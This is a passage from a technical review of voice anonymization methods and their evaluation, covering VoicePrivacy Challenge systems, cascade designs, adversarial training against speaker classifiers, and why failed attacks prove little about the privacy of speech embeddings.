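| Autoencoder, learned | 34% | 27% | 39% |

The k-means version is good evidence for separation because it removed the most speaker information and also kept the speech sounds most distinct. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced speaker accuracy further, to 12%, without increasing the speech-sound error. The CPC model with a learned codebook lost the speech sounds entirely, but the speaker could still be identified in 24% of recordings, so discarding a lot of information does not necessarily remove speaker identity.

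Aloufi and colleagues adapted the attacker to the filter by training its classifiers on the quantized features. The classifiers were small and used an average over the whole recording, but their 12% accuracy at identifying speakers was still about 150 times better than guessing among 1,251 people. With the k-means features, they identified gender correctly only 44% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. That looks more like a problem with the classifiers or the data than proof that the filter had removed gender information.

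Speech recognition also got worse, at least when EDGY turned the quantized features back into audio for existing recognizers. Amazon's word error rate rose from 17.3% to 23.2%, the roughly 6-point increase that Aloufi and colleagues emphasize. Google's rose from 18.5% to 85.0%. Much of the damage probably came from the synthesizer, because rebuilding the audio without any quantization raised Google's rate to 63.1%.

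A device can filter identity out of the speech it sends to the cloud and still support voice login. Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2022), in *On-Device Voice Authentication with Paralinguistic Privacy*, built a system that checks the owner's voice on the device and gives the company a cryptographic key as proof. The device can then filter the speech before sending it. In their tests, the system verified legitimate users with 98.7% accuracy.

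### Removing traits from a speaker embedding

Removing unwanted information from a speaker embedding is harder, because the embedding is meant to identify the speaker. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* describes two attempts to remove gender, age and accent while keeping the embedding usable for speaker verification, so a low equal error rate (EER) is good here.

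The researchers used recordings of 11,209 people from Common Voice. Their base model trains without speaker labels, by making the embeddings of two altered clips from one recording similar and those of different recordings dissimilar. For the first attempt, adversarial debiasing, they attached three small classifiers that try to predict the speaker's gender, age group and accent from the embedding. The classifiers train normally, but a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the embedding model. The model therefore changes in whatever direction makes the classifiers worse. In effect, it minimizes

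L_contrastive − λ (L_gender + L_age + L_accent)

where the L terms are the errors on each task and λ sets how hard the model tries to defeat the classifiers.

As λ rose from 0.2 to 5, a linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 91% to 67%, but the verification EER rose from 24% to 40%. A stronger probe, a small neural network, identified age group about 47% of the time and accent about 41% of the time at every setting. The model therefore became much worse at verification but hid only gender to any great extent.

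Their other method, a causal bottleneck, splits the embedding into two branches. The first is trained to predict the three traits. The second is trained against the same adversarial classifiers, and a penalty discourages the two branches from varying together. Only the second branch is used for verification. Gender accuracy on that branch fell to between 58% and 70%, but its EERs ranged from 41% to 69%, so it was little use for recognizing speakers.

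The gender scores are hard to interpret because 80% of the speakers are men. Always answering "male" would score 80%, but a probe that gives extra weight to women can score 67% and still be detecting gender. The results are clearer on a second dataset of voice-assistant requests, where gender accuracy under adversarial debiasing fell from 82% to 53% and the EER rose from 33% to 46%.

This is poor evidence that traits can be cleanly separated from identity. How much removing a trait harms speaker verification depends on the method, though. When Luu and colleagues confined gender to a single dimension and deleted that dimension, the EER rose by less than one percentage point.

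Anonymization avoids this trade-off. It doesn't need the embedding to recognize anybody, so it can throw the whole thing away and use another.

### Replacing the speaker embedding

B1 is the organizers' oldest baseline built on this idea. Tomashenko and colleagues describe it in enough detail to trace how it processes a recording.

1. A network trained for speech recognition computes 256 numbers for each frame. These come from a narrow layer called a bottleneck and are meant to represent the words.
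2. A pitch tracker extracts the pitch curve.
3. An x-vector network computes a 512-number speaker embedding for the whole utterance.
4. The system compares this embedding with a pool of other people's, keeps the 200 farthest away, draws 100 of those at random and averages them.
5. A neural synthesizer produces new speech from the bottleneck features, the original pitch curve and the averaged embedding.

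The fourth step, in symbols, is

s_anon = (1/100) Σ sⱼ

where the sum runs over the 100 drawn embeddings. The average is a voice that belongs to nobody in the pool. But the random draw adds less variety than one might expect. If one entry of the embedding has standard deviation σ across the 200 candidates, then the average of 100 drawn without replacement has standard deviation σ/√199, or about σ/14. Repeated draws land close together. Which 200 candidates are farthest also depends on the original voice, so two recordings of one person tend to get similar pseudo-speakers. Champion found that the choice of target voice can bias privacy tests and preferred to convert everyone to the same one.

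The bottleneck features are probably a bigger problem. The recognizer needs them to identify speech sounds, but Champion found that they also contain a lot of speaker information. If so, swapping the speaker embedding still leaves information about the speaker's identity in the features. Training the recognizer to defeat a speaker classifier did not improve privacy, so Champion quantized the features instead.

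In this design, quantization happens inside the recognizer while it trains. The network has to recognize speech using only codebook entries, which pushes the entries to represent speech sounds. Champion's training objective has three parts:

L = L_recognition + Σ ‖sg[h] − q‖² + β Σ ‖h − sg[q]‖²

The symbol sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The middle term moves codebook entries towards the frames they replace. The last term, with β = 0.25, keeps the frames from drifting away from the codebook. The choice of nearest entry changes abruptly and has no usable gradient, so training copies the gradient for q directly to h.

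The VoicePrivacy organizers adopted this design as baselines B5 and B6. B5 starts from wav2vec 2.0 and B6 from plain filterbank features. In both, the synthesizer receives the codebook entries, the pitch curve and a label for one of 247 target voices, but no speaker embedding computed from the original recording.

Matassoni and colleagues address the same leak without a codebook. They copy each training recording and randomly shift the copy's pitch and formants (the resonances of the throat and mouth), each by a factor of up to 1.4. They then fine-tune WavLM to transcribe both versions correctly and give them similar embeddings. If the model succeeds, its embeddings no longer depend on the features that were altered. A voice-conversion system then combines these embeddings with another speaker's embedding to produce the disguised speech.

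Matassoni and colleagues report state-of-the-art concealment of the speaker with little loss of intelligibility. But the method can only train WavLM to ignore what the alteration changes. Rhythm and accent are the same in both copies, so the method does not train WavLM to ignore them. Matassoni and colleagues also acknowledge that embeddings with enough acoustic detail for high-quality synthesis inevitably include some information about the speaker.

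### Borrowing frames from other people

Nearest-neighbour voice conversion changes the speaker's voice without trying to split speech into words and voice. It relies on WavLM giving similar embeddings to similar sounds, even when different people make them. The system computes WavLM embeddings for the original recording and for a collection of recordings by a randomly chosen target speaker. It then replaces each original frame with the average of the k most similar target frames, where k is usually four. A synthesizer turns the new sequence into sound.

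Every frame of the output now comes from the target speaker, but the search picks the target frames that most closely resemble the original, and they may resemble it in more than the speech sound. If the original speaker says a vowel in a high, breathy way, the closest match is likely to be the target's highest, breathiest version. The order and timing of the frames also stay the same.

T9, a Nanjing team's entry to the 2024 challenge, mixes voices more thoroughly. For each utterance, it picks four speakers at random from a pool and takes 50 recordings from each. It computes WavLM embeddings for these 200 recordings and groups the embeddings into 2,000 clusters. At each cluster centre, it blends the four nearest embeddings using random weights, producing frames that match no real person's voice. T9 also extracts emotion features from the original recording and adds them back before synthesis.

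### Codecs with separate codes

A neural audio codec compresses sound into short codes and decodes them back into sound. Some codecs use different codes for different aspects of speech, so an anonymization system can change the speaker code and leave the others alone.

In baseline B4, one model converts the original recording into "semantic" codes that represent what the person said. The system combines these with "acoustic" codes from a randomly chosen pseudo-speaker, and a language model generates a new sequence of acoustic codes for the original words in that voice. The codec then decodes this sequence into sound.

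T10, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China and its partners, trains its own codec to represent speaker identity, words and pitch separately. It uses other models as teachers for each part, and trains the codec to preserve emotion frame by frame. To anonymize a recording, it replaces the speaker vector with a mixture:

s_anon = α · s̄ + (1 − α) · ŝ

Here s̄ is the average of several speakers from a pool, ŝ is a vector drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, and α is between 0 and 1. A high α gives a voice close to the pool average, which the synthesizer handles well. A lower α makes the pseudo-speaker less predictable but tends to degrade the speech. The team submitted two versions, T10-1 with α = 0.9 and T10-2 with α = 0.8.

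### How these systems scored in 2024

The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge tested all of these approaches, except that of Matassoni and colleagues, in the same way. It received 36 submissions from 13 teams. Each system had to treat every utterance independently, either by drawing a new pseudo-speaker each time or by giving everyone the same one. This rule prevented systems from using speaker labels to assign each person a consistent new voice.

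The organizers grouped the 36 systems by whether their EER against the semi-informed attacker reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and ranked those in each group by how well they preserved words and emotion. Twenty-eight systems reached 10%, 21 reached 20%, 15 reached 30% and only six reached 40%.

The table shows the systems most relevant to the case for separation, ordered by EER. A high EER is good again here. T numbers identify teams, so T19-1 and T19-2 are two systems from one team.

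| System | Method | EER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% |
| T14-1 | Quantized autoencoder, averaged speaker embedding | 5.1% | 5.28% |
| B1 | Recognizer features, averaged speaker embedding | 6.1% | 2.91% |
| T8-2 | Nearest neighbours | 6.9% | 3.05% |
| T19-1 | Nearest neighbours | 7.0% | 2.45% |
| T19-2 | Nearest neighbours, two WavLM layers | 9.4% | 2.44% |
| T12-1 | Codec, new speaker code | 9.7% | 4.60% |
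| B6 | Quantized recognizer features, from filterbanks | 21.2% | 9.09% |
| T17 | Codec, new speaker code and altered prosody | 27.2% | 3.02% |
| B4 | Codec with language model | 30.3% | 5.90% |
| B5 | Quantized recognizer features, from wav2vec 2.0 | 34.3% | 4.37% |
| T9 | Blended WavLM frames | 34.5% | 2.37% |
| T10-1 | Codec, α = 0.9 | 36.9% | 2.57% |
| T10-2 | Codec, α = 0.8 | 40.4% | 3.22% |

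Replacing only the speaker embedding gives almost no protection against this attacker. B1 raises the EER by just 1.5 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour systems preserve the words very well but aren't much better at hiding the speaker, with EERs that all stay below 10%. These results count against the simplest version of the argument, in which identity sits in one removable vector.

Quantization doesn't automatically solve the problem either. T14-1 combines quantized content with B1's method of choosing a pseudo-speaker, and its EER is 5.1%. B5 also quantizes, and its EER is 34.3%. The systems differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate a cause, but one obvious difference is that B5 learns its codebook while training to recognize speech. That fits the results from EDGY, where the codebook that best preserved speech sounds also leaked the least identity. The input matters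 too, since B6, which applies the same quantization to a recognizer built on filterbank features, does worse than B5 on both measures.

T12-1 and T17 both adapt FACodec, a ready-made codec. T12-1 replaces the speaker code with a noisy average of voices of the opposite gender and gets an EER of 9.7%. T17 replaces the speaker code and also tries to remove speaker information from the prosody codes, and it gets 27.2%. Much of the speaker's identity seems to have been in codes meant to carry other information. But T17 may have broken the rule that utterances be processed independently, because it computed an average over the whole dataset beforehand.

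T9 is the best evidence for separation among the systems that followed the rules. Its WER is only half a percentage point higher than the original speech's, and the emotion classifier kept most of its accuracy on T9's output. At T9's EER, an attacker would miss about 340 of the 997 same-speaker pairs and wrongly match about 7,100 pairs of strangers. Only about one in twelve of the attacker's matches would be correct, compared with about half for the original speech.

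T10-2 looks even better, but its EER may be inflated. The rules required each team to anonymize the attacker's training speech utterance by utterance, using the same random procedure as for the test recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues say that neither T10 system fully complied, which may have weakened the attacker.

If a team gave each training speaker one pseudo-speaker for all their recordings, the verifier could learn to recognize the pseudo-speakers instead of the faint traces of the original voices. It would then do badly on the test recordings, where the pseudo-speaker changes with each recording, and the system would appear more private than it is. Nobody can tell from the published score how much of T10-2's 40.4% comes from an effect like this.

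T25-1 is a safer example of a system with an EER above 40%. It takes its content codes from B5, predicts the speaker's emotion, and copies the voice and style of someone else's recording with the same emotion. Its EER was 42.1% and its WER 4.44%. It broke the rules by using an emotion recognizer trained on the challenge's emotion test collection, which could inflate its emotion score but has no obvious bearing on privacy. After the evaluation, the team switched to a permitted recognizer and got an EER of 42.8% and a WER of 4.45%. So a system can reach an EER of 40% under this attacker without reducing speech to a transcript, though T25-1's output has more than twice the word error rate of the original speech.

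Small differences between these scores don't mean much. The test has only 29 enrolled speakers, and the attacker's verifier used the same design and untuned settings for every system. Team 12's variations on B5 suggest how unstable the scores can be. Smoothing the pitch curve raised B5's EER from 34.3% to 42.8%. Adding random noise to the smoothed curve then lowered the EER to 33.1%, although noise should have made the speaker harder to recognize, or at least no easier. The verifier may have trained better on the noisy version. When other researchers later built stronger attackers, the EERs of several leading systems fell substantially.

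## The case for keeping only the words

A system that separates speech into parts always passes something besides the words to its synthesizer, such as the pitch curve or the timing of each frame. Its designers hope this material carries little of the speaker's identity, but they can only find out by testing. A cascade avoids this problem by turning the recording into text with a speech recognizer and having a text-to-speech model read the text aloud in another voice.

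### What gets through a transcript

A three-second sentence takes up 96 kilobytes as audio. As text, it is perhaps ten words, or about 50 bytes. The text doesn't record pitch or vowel length, so the synthesizer supplies its own. If two people say the same sentence and the recognizer transcribes both correctly, the transcripts are identical, and nothing in the synthesized speech can show which of them was talking.

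Information theory makes this precise. Call the speaker S, the transcript T and the new speech Y. As long as the synthesizer receives only T, plus a voice picked without reference to the original recording,

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; T)

The mutual information I(S; Y) between the speaker S and the speech Y measures how much hearing Y reduces an attacker's uncertainty about S. By the data processing inequality, no later step can restore information that the transcript has lost.

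The inequality holds against every attacker, including those using models that don't exist yet. This is the best argument for cascades, since an EER measures only how well the tested attacker does. The inequality also covers embeddings computed from the new speech, because computing them is another processing step.

The transcript can still reveal something about the speaker. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* that vocabulary and turns of phrase can re-identify someone whose voice is completely disguised. The transcript also contains the recognizer's mistakes, some of which may depend on the speaker's accent.

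Passing on pitch, energy or durations weakens the guarantee. If P stands for these measurements, the limit becomes

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; T) + I(S; P | T)

where the last term is whatever P reveals about the speaker to someone who already has the transcript. Adding noise to P may not shrink this term much. B3, the baseline that randomly scales the pitch and energy of each speech sound, uses factors that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Because B3 draws them independently, their average over a sentence of 30 sounds has a standard deviation of only 0.04. The noise disguises a single vowel but barely changes any overall level that the measurements carry.

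Muletta, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer*, found a more obvious leak. Their system transcribes speech with Whisper, but it also gives the synthesizer quantized codes from the original recording to preserve the prosody. Occasionally the output drifted back towards the original speaker's voice mid-sentence, probably because the synthesizer was drawing on those codes. They ran the output through the system again, several times if necessary, and kept the version that best balanced privacy and intelligibility. The first version was kept only 19.6% of the time. A synthesizer that receives only text can't drift back in this way, because it gets no information about how the original speaker sounded.

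### The cascades of 2024

The Johns Hopkins team built the purest cascade in the 2024 challenge, T8-1. In *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) explain that they left out prosody because they expected it to reveal the speaker's identity, although they also expected it to help preserve emotion. T8-1 transcribes speech with the medium-sized English version of Whisper, then synthesizes each transcript with the text-to-speech model VITS, using a voice drawn at random from 904.

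T8-1 had the highest EER in the challenge, 49.5%. At that rate, an attacker would miss about 494 of the 997 same-speaker pairs and wrongly match about 10,200 different-speaker pairs. About 4.7% of the attacker's matches would be correct, compared with 4.6% if the attacker chose pairs at random.

T8-1's word error rate was 3.75%, about twice that of the original speech but lower than T25-1's 4.44%. Most of the errors probably come from transcription, since Whisper's transcripts of the test recordings had a word error rate of 3.29%.

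Tomashenko and colleagues caution that an EER near 50% can reflect a weak attacker instead of good anonymization. T8-1's design is a separate reason to believe that the voice is gone, but not that the wording can't identify the speaker.

T30-2 also combines Whisper with VITS, but it adds features derived from the original pitch curve and a set of emotion prototypes. Its EER was 46.3% and its WER 4.78%, both slightly worse than T8-1's, and it preserved emotion no better. So a system can pass on some pitch information without helping this attacker much. The two systems use VITS models trained on different data, which might explain the gap.

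Durations look like a greater privacy risk. In *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024) attacked B3 and T8-1 by comparing only how long speakers hold each speech sound on average. With one recording on each side of the comparison, the EER was about 40% for B3 and 49% for T8-1. With 60 recordings on each side, it fell as low as 7.0% for B3 and 26.3% for T8-1.

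The result for B3 makes sense because B3 keeps the original durations. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi, 2025) reports that a neural network trained on durations reduced B3's EER to 3.9% with just eight recordings on each side. The 26.3% for T8-1 is more surprising, since VITS never receives the original durations. Any remaining clue has to come from the transcript, perhaps because each reader's book contains different words and VITS times them differently.

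### One cascade with and without prosody

B3 and T8-1 use different recognizers and synthesizers, so they differ in more than durations. Two baselines for the multilingual track of the 2026 challenge, BM2 and BM3, come closer to a controlled experiment. Both transcribe speech with Whisper, generate an artificial speaker embedding, and synthesize new speech with the multilingual model IMS Toucan. BM2 also measures the pitch, energy and duration of each sound in the original recording. It modifies the pitch and energy, then passes them to the synthesizer with the unmodified durations. BM3 instead estimates all three from the text.

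Miao and colleagues tested both on audiobook recordings in four languages, with an attacker fine-tuned separately on disguised speech in each language.

| Language | BM2 EER | BM3 EER | BM2 WER | BM3 WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.64% | 46.53% | 44.22% | 22.47% |
| Spanish | 10.02% | 45.66% | 34.12% | 16.34% |
| German | 12.10% | 47.26% | 32.38% | 31.34% |
| English | 8.46% | 22.69% | 17.11% | 13.61% |
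| Published mean | 11.81% | 40.54% | 30.99% | 21.97% |

The mean equal error rate (EER) rose from 11.81% with BM2, which keeps the original prosody, to 40.54% with BM3, which removes it. This is the best evidence for keeping only the words, because the two systems differ in little else. In German, BM2 gave almost no protection, since the EER on undisguised speech was already 11.39%. The comparison can't show whether pitch, energy or duration reveals the most about a speaker's identity, because BM3 removes all three at once.

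BM3 also had a lower word error rate in every language, though only just in German. Passing on the prosody therefore made the words harder to recognize as well as the speaker easier to identify. One possible reason is that BM2's measurements or random changes give the synthesizer unnatural combinations of pitch and timing. (The published mean WERs don't quite match the results by language, which average 31.96% for BM2 and 20.94% for BM3. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

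A weaker attacker could easily have missed BM2's problem. Muletta and colleagues tested a similar system that was also built from Whisper and IMS Toucan and preserved prosody. They attacked it with a ready-made verifier that they did not retrain on disguised speech. The average EER over seven languages was 46% on Common Voice and 44% on the audiobook collection that the 2026 challenge uses.

### The English exception

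BM3 protects English speakers far less than speakers of the other languages. The development recordings show the same pattern, with an EER of 23.69% in English and at least 46% in the other three languages, so the gap is probably not specific to the test recordings. It also isn't explained by the attacker having more English material to compare against, since the attacker had about 14 known recordings per speaker in English and 17 to 21 in the other languages.

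Miao and colleagues do not explain the difference, so any explanation is a hypothesis. But by the data processing inequality, if BM3 really passes on only text, the attacker must be using information in the transcripts.

Other English tests give some support for this. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, call this kind of cascade a perfect anonymizer except that it keeps the speaker's wording. They cite an EER of 48.2% for one against the standard 2024 attacker, and measured 34.8% on LibriSpeech with a larger version of the attacker's network. On spontaneous English conversations, the EER stayed between 43% and 46%. They conclude that LibriSpeech readers can be identified by the vocabulary of the books they read aloud.

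However, the French, Spanish and German readers were also reading books, so distinctive wording can't be the whole explanation. The attacker may be better at exploiting distinctive wording in English. Its voice-converted pretraining speech came from LibriSpeech, which is entirely English (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *DAST*). LibriSpeech and the English recordings in the 2026 test also come from the same library of volunteer audiobooks, so some readers or books may appear in both.

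More accurate transcripts could also have helped the attacker, since English had the lowest word error rate. But Spanish had a word error rate less than three percentage points higher and an EER twice as high, so transcript accuracy is unlikely to explain much on its own.

BM3 may also pass on slightly more than text. B3, the system it extends, rejects any artificial voice that is too similar to the original speaker's. If BM3 does the same, its choice of voice depends a little on who is speaking. But that would apply in all four languages, so it doesn't explain why English is different.

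Researchers could test these ideas by shuffling the transcripts among the speakers before synthesis. If the English EER then rose to about 50%, the leak would be in the transcripts. If it stayed near 23%, something else would be revealing who the speakers were.

Whatever the cause, the English result makes T8-1's 49.5% less reassuring, because T8-1 also reads out English audiobooks and was scored against the weaker 2024 attacker.

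### How transcription errors affect privacy

Transcription errors could make the speaker harder or easier to identify. A recognizer that gets a rare surname wrong removes a clue. But if a speaker's accent makes it write "tree" for "three" every time, the error becomes a clue, and the synthetic voice will repeat it.

Franzreb and colleagues tested an attacker that was given only the sequence of speech sounds, without their pitch or length. On LibriSpeech, its EER was 30.4% for the original recordings and 32.3% for the cascade's output. On the spontaneous conversations, it was 42.1% and 48.5%. They argue that the original and the output have the same sequence of sounds, apart from transcription errors. If so, those errors slightly hindered the attacker overall.

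That reading may overstate the effect of the errors. Software that extracts speech sounds from an original recording can also pick up the speaker's accented pronunciation, which the synthetic voice replaces with its own. The speakers in the conversations have many accents, so this could explain much of the larger gap there.

Garbling the words does little to hide the speaker if other identifying information remains in the speech. BM2's French output had a word error rate of 44%, but the attacker's EER was still under 17%.

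### What a cascade costs

T8-1 gets about one word in 27 wrong on clearly read English. BM3 gets roughly one in five wrong across the four languages, and nearly one in three in German. Some of these errors come from the recognizer used for scoring, which has a word error rate of 4% to 6% even on the original recordings. But a cascade's errors can be harder to notice than noise or distortion, because the synthetic voice pronounces a wrong word as clearly as a right one.

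A cascade removes most laughter, hesitation and sarcasm. The emotion classifier scored 30.6% on T8-1's output, not far above chance, so a call centre would learn almost nothing from that output about which customers are angry. A cascade also can't help with tasks that need the speaker's own voice, such as voice login or listening for signs of illness, because an embedding computed from its output describes the synthetic voice.

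An organization that needs only the words could keep the transcript and delete the audio. Synthesizing new speech is useful mainly when existing software requires audio input or when people want to listen to the result.

### Mixing cascades with voice conversion

To recover some of the lost emotion, the Johns Hopkins team also tried using the cascade on only some recordings. For each recording, the system chooses at random between the cascade (T8-1) and the team's nearest-neighbour voice converter (T8-2), which preserves emotion much better but hides the speaker poorly. The table compares the measured EERs on the test recordings with those expected if the EER rose in proportion to the cascade's share of recordings.

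| Share sent through the cascade | Proportional EER | Measured EER |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (T8-2) | – | 7.4% |
| 20% (T8-3) | 15.6% | 22.7% |
| 32.5% (T8-4) | 20.7% | 34.1% |
| 40% (T8-5) | 23.7% | 40.7% |
| 100% (T8-1) | – | 48.1% |

In the organizers' run, T8-5 had an EER of 41.3% and a WER of about 3.2%. So sending two-fifths of the recordings through the cascade seems to give most of the protection of sending them all.

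Li and colleagues compare the effect to data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in a model's training data. Two-fifths of the attacker's training recordings carry a speaker's label but no trace of that speaker's voice, and training on them makes the verifier worse at recognizing everyone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an informed adversary can offset much of this effect. For example, an attacker who could tell the two kinds of output apart could discard the cascade's recordings and train only on the converted ones.

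With a stronger attacker, Arefeen and colleagues reduced T8-5's EER from 41.3% to 25.9%. That was still the highest EER among the seven systems they attacked, which did not include T8-1. But it is close to the proportional estimate of 23.7%, which suggests that the poisoning had almost stopped working. If so, the three-fifths of recordings that went through voice conversion have little protection, which the average does not show.

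## The case that removal hides identity only from the attacks tried

The Johns Hopkins mixture of cascade and voice conversion lost much of its protection when other researchers built a better attacker. Sceptics expect this to keep happening. They argue that a good test result shows only that one attacker failed, and that the speaker's identity may still be recoverable by another. Much of their case goes back to a 2019 experiment.

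### A recognizer trained to hide its speakers

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, wanted a phone to compute embeddings and send them to a server for automatic speech recognition (ASR). An encoder on the phone turns sound into embeddings, and decoders on the server turn those into text. During training, a third network, the adversary, tries to name the speaker from the embeddings. The encoder and decoders train to minimize

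L_recognition − α L_speaker

where L_recognition is the transcription loss, L_speaker is the adversary's loss, and α sets how much weight hiding the speaker gets. The adversary trains to make L_speaker small, while the encoder gains when L_speaker is large.

As in the adversarial debiasing of speaker embeddings, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder, and here it also scales the signal by α. If g_r and g_s are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the encoder's weights θ, and η is the step size, each training step changes the weights by

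θ ← θ − η (g_r − α g_s)

The first term makes the speech easier to transcribe, and the second makes the speaker harder to name.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the resulting embeddings in two ways. First, they froze the encoder, trained the adversary further, and counted how often it identified the speaker correctly in new recordings of the 251 people in its training data. Second, they trained an x-vector verifier on the embeddings and measured its EER on 29 people who were not in the encoder's training data.

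| Attacker's input | Accuracy, 251 known speakers | EER, 29 unseen speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filterbank features | 93.1% | 5.7% | – |
| Embeddings, α = 0 (no adversary) | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Embeddings, α = 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Embeddings, α = 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

In the first test, with α = 2, the adversary named the speaker correctly in about 13 of 502 recordings, down from 232 without adversarial training. *Privacy-driven speech transformation with adversarial learning* (Srivastava and Vauquier, 2020) reports that earlier studies had used this kind of test to measure privacy.

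In the second test, adversarial training gave no protection. The EER fell from 23.1% to 19.6%, so the attacker would miss about 195 of the 997 same-speaker pairs instead of 230. With only 29 speakers, this is weak evidence that adversarial training made speakers easier to re-identify. But all the protection in the table comes from ordinary training for speech recognition, which had already raised the EER from 5.7% to 23.1%.

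The two results differ because the first test used the same speakers and the same kind of network that the encoder had trained against. An encoder can learn to stop one classifier from telling 251 speakers apart without removing what distinguishes voices in general. A real attacker uses a different network and is usually looking for someone who wasn't in the encoder's training data. Srivastava and colleagues also suggest that the adversary may have been too small or trained on too few speakers, and that it learned to identify speakers, whereas the attacker's task is to compare them.

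Champion tried again with 1,417 speakers and repeatedly froze the encoder so that the adversary could catch up. The adversary's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 4.2%, and by the end the speaker classifier could no longer learn to use the features. But when Champion synthesized speech from those features and retrained a verifier on it, the verifier distinguished speakers about as well as before. Its EER went from 8.7% to 7.8% on LibriSpeech and from 10.8% to 11.8% on VCTK, another speech collection. Champion suggests that the encoder may add a kind of noise that defeats one network design but leaves the information usable by others.

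Developers still use the technique. Jalal, Parada and colleagues (2023), in *On-Device Speaker Anonymization of Acoustic Embeddings for ASR*, report that it cut speaker recognition accuracy from 22.1% to 14.8%, a relative reduction of 33%. They measured this with another classification test and reported no verification test.

### Why a failed attack proves little

This problem had already appeared in work on text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text models against an adversary until the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained afterwards on the same embeddings did substantially better. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) hid gender from the family of classifiers it was designed to defeat, but other nonlinear classifiers could still recover it.

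Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the general reason, in a paper about what text embeddings reveal about grammar. Applied to speech, let S be the speaker and E the embedding. H(S) is the uncertainty about the speaker beforehand, in bits, and H(S | E) is the uncertainty left for an ideal observer who sees the embedding. Nobody can calculate H(S | E) directly, because that requires the true probability of each speaker given each embedding. A probe supplies estimated probabilities q instead. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q for the correct speaker, is

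H_q(S | E) = H(S | E) + D

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. So the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, and the information in the embedding satisfies

I(S; E) ≥ H(S) − H_q(S | E)

Suppose there are 256 equally likely speakers, so H(S) is 8 bits. If a probe has a cross-entropy of 3 bits, the embedding leaks at least 5 bits about the speaker. If the cross-entropy is 8 bits, the lower bound is zero, so the embedding might contain nothing about the speaker, or it might identify the speaker completely in a form this probe can't decode.

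It's easy to build an embedding that hides identity from one probe but not another. Suppose it holds two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their product is always +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, so neither number alone is enough to tell who is speaking. A logistic regression probe, which can only weight and add the numbers, gets a cross-entropy of 1 bit at best, the same as guessing between the two speakers. A probe that multiplies them identifies the speaker every time.

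Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, since it gives the tightest bound. But this is only a lower bound on the leak, and a promise of privacy needs an upper bound. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) finds a similar, more general asymmetry. Samples can give a reliable upper bound on cross-entropy, but without assumptions about the data, their use in showing that a large amount of uncertainty exists is severely limited.

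A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the information in advance, as a cascade does by passing on only text. Adding calibrated noise can also give a formal privacy guarantee, although the guarantee reported in *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) is much weaker than the protection measured against actual attacks.

### Overlapping cues

So far the argument shows only that information might survive. Sceptics also have a reason to expect that it will, which is that a speaker's identity shows in several ways at once, including timbre, timing, accent and choice of words. If A and B are two such cues, deleting A reduces the attacker's information by

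I(S; A, B) − I(S; B) = I(S; A | B)

or what A reveals to someone who already has B. The more the cues overlap, the less the deletion achieves. Raising the pitch of a deep voice, for instance, does little to hide that the speaker is a large man if the resonances of his throat still show it.

Champion found that shifting the pitch curve and adding noise to it raised the EER above 40% for a verifier that received only the pitch. But the same change made no difference to the privacy of a complete anonymization system, because the speech-recognition features still identified the speaker.

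Overlap may also explain some of the trouble with adversarial training. An encoder learns to hide whatever cues its adversary uses. If the adversary can identify every speaker from timbre, learning rhythm would barely improve its accuracy, so the encoder gets little pressure to remove rhythm.

Several cues to identity can survive together in disguised telephone conversations. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, disguised such calls with Stream-Voice-Anon and attacked them with models trained only on original speech. With 15 utterances on each side of the comparison, the EER was 37.6% from the audio embeddings alone. Adding three simple measures of pitch and timing lowered it to 31.1%, and adding the words instead lowered it to 29.8%. A better way of pooling the audio lowered the EER to 22.8% without any extra cues,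 so the audio may already have contained some of the information that the words and timing added.

### How small leaks add up

Even a tiny leak can matter if the attacker has many recordings. Picking out one person among about 8.4 million takes 23 bits, because 2²³ is 8,388,608. Suppose each disguised utterance leaks half a bit about the speaker. After n independent utterances, the number of candidates left is roughly

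2^(23 − n/2)

Ten utterances would narrow the pool to about 262,000 people, 40 to eight, and 46 to one. Someone who talks to a voice assistant a few times a day produces that many in a couple of weeks.

The half-bit rate is an assumption chosen for illustration. The few available measurements are of undisguised speech. In *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025) estimated that a short stretch of telephone speech reveals on average 0.99 bits through its pitch distribution, 2.45 through its speech sounds and 0.66 through its wording style. If these were independent, they would total 4.1 bits, enough to narrow the 11,696 speakers in the collection to about 680.

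Real cues are correlated, though, and so are successive utterances. A second recording of a deep voice mostly confirms that the voice is deep. When Bäckström and colleagues measured pitch over longer stretches of speech, the identifying information grew far more slowly than the theoretical limits allow, then levelled off and even fell slightly, probably because people's voices vary. Overlap between cues also creates a tension in the sceptics' case, because it makes identity hard to remove but means that the surviving cues add less to one another.

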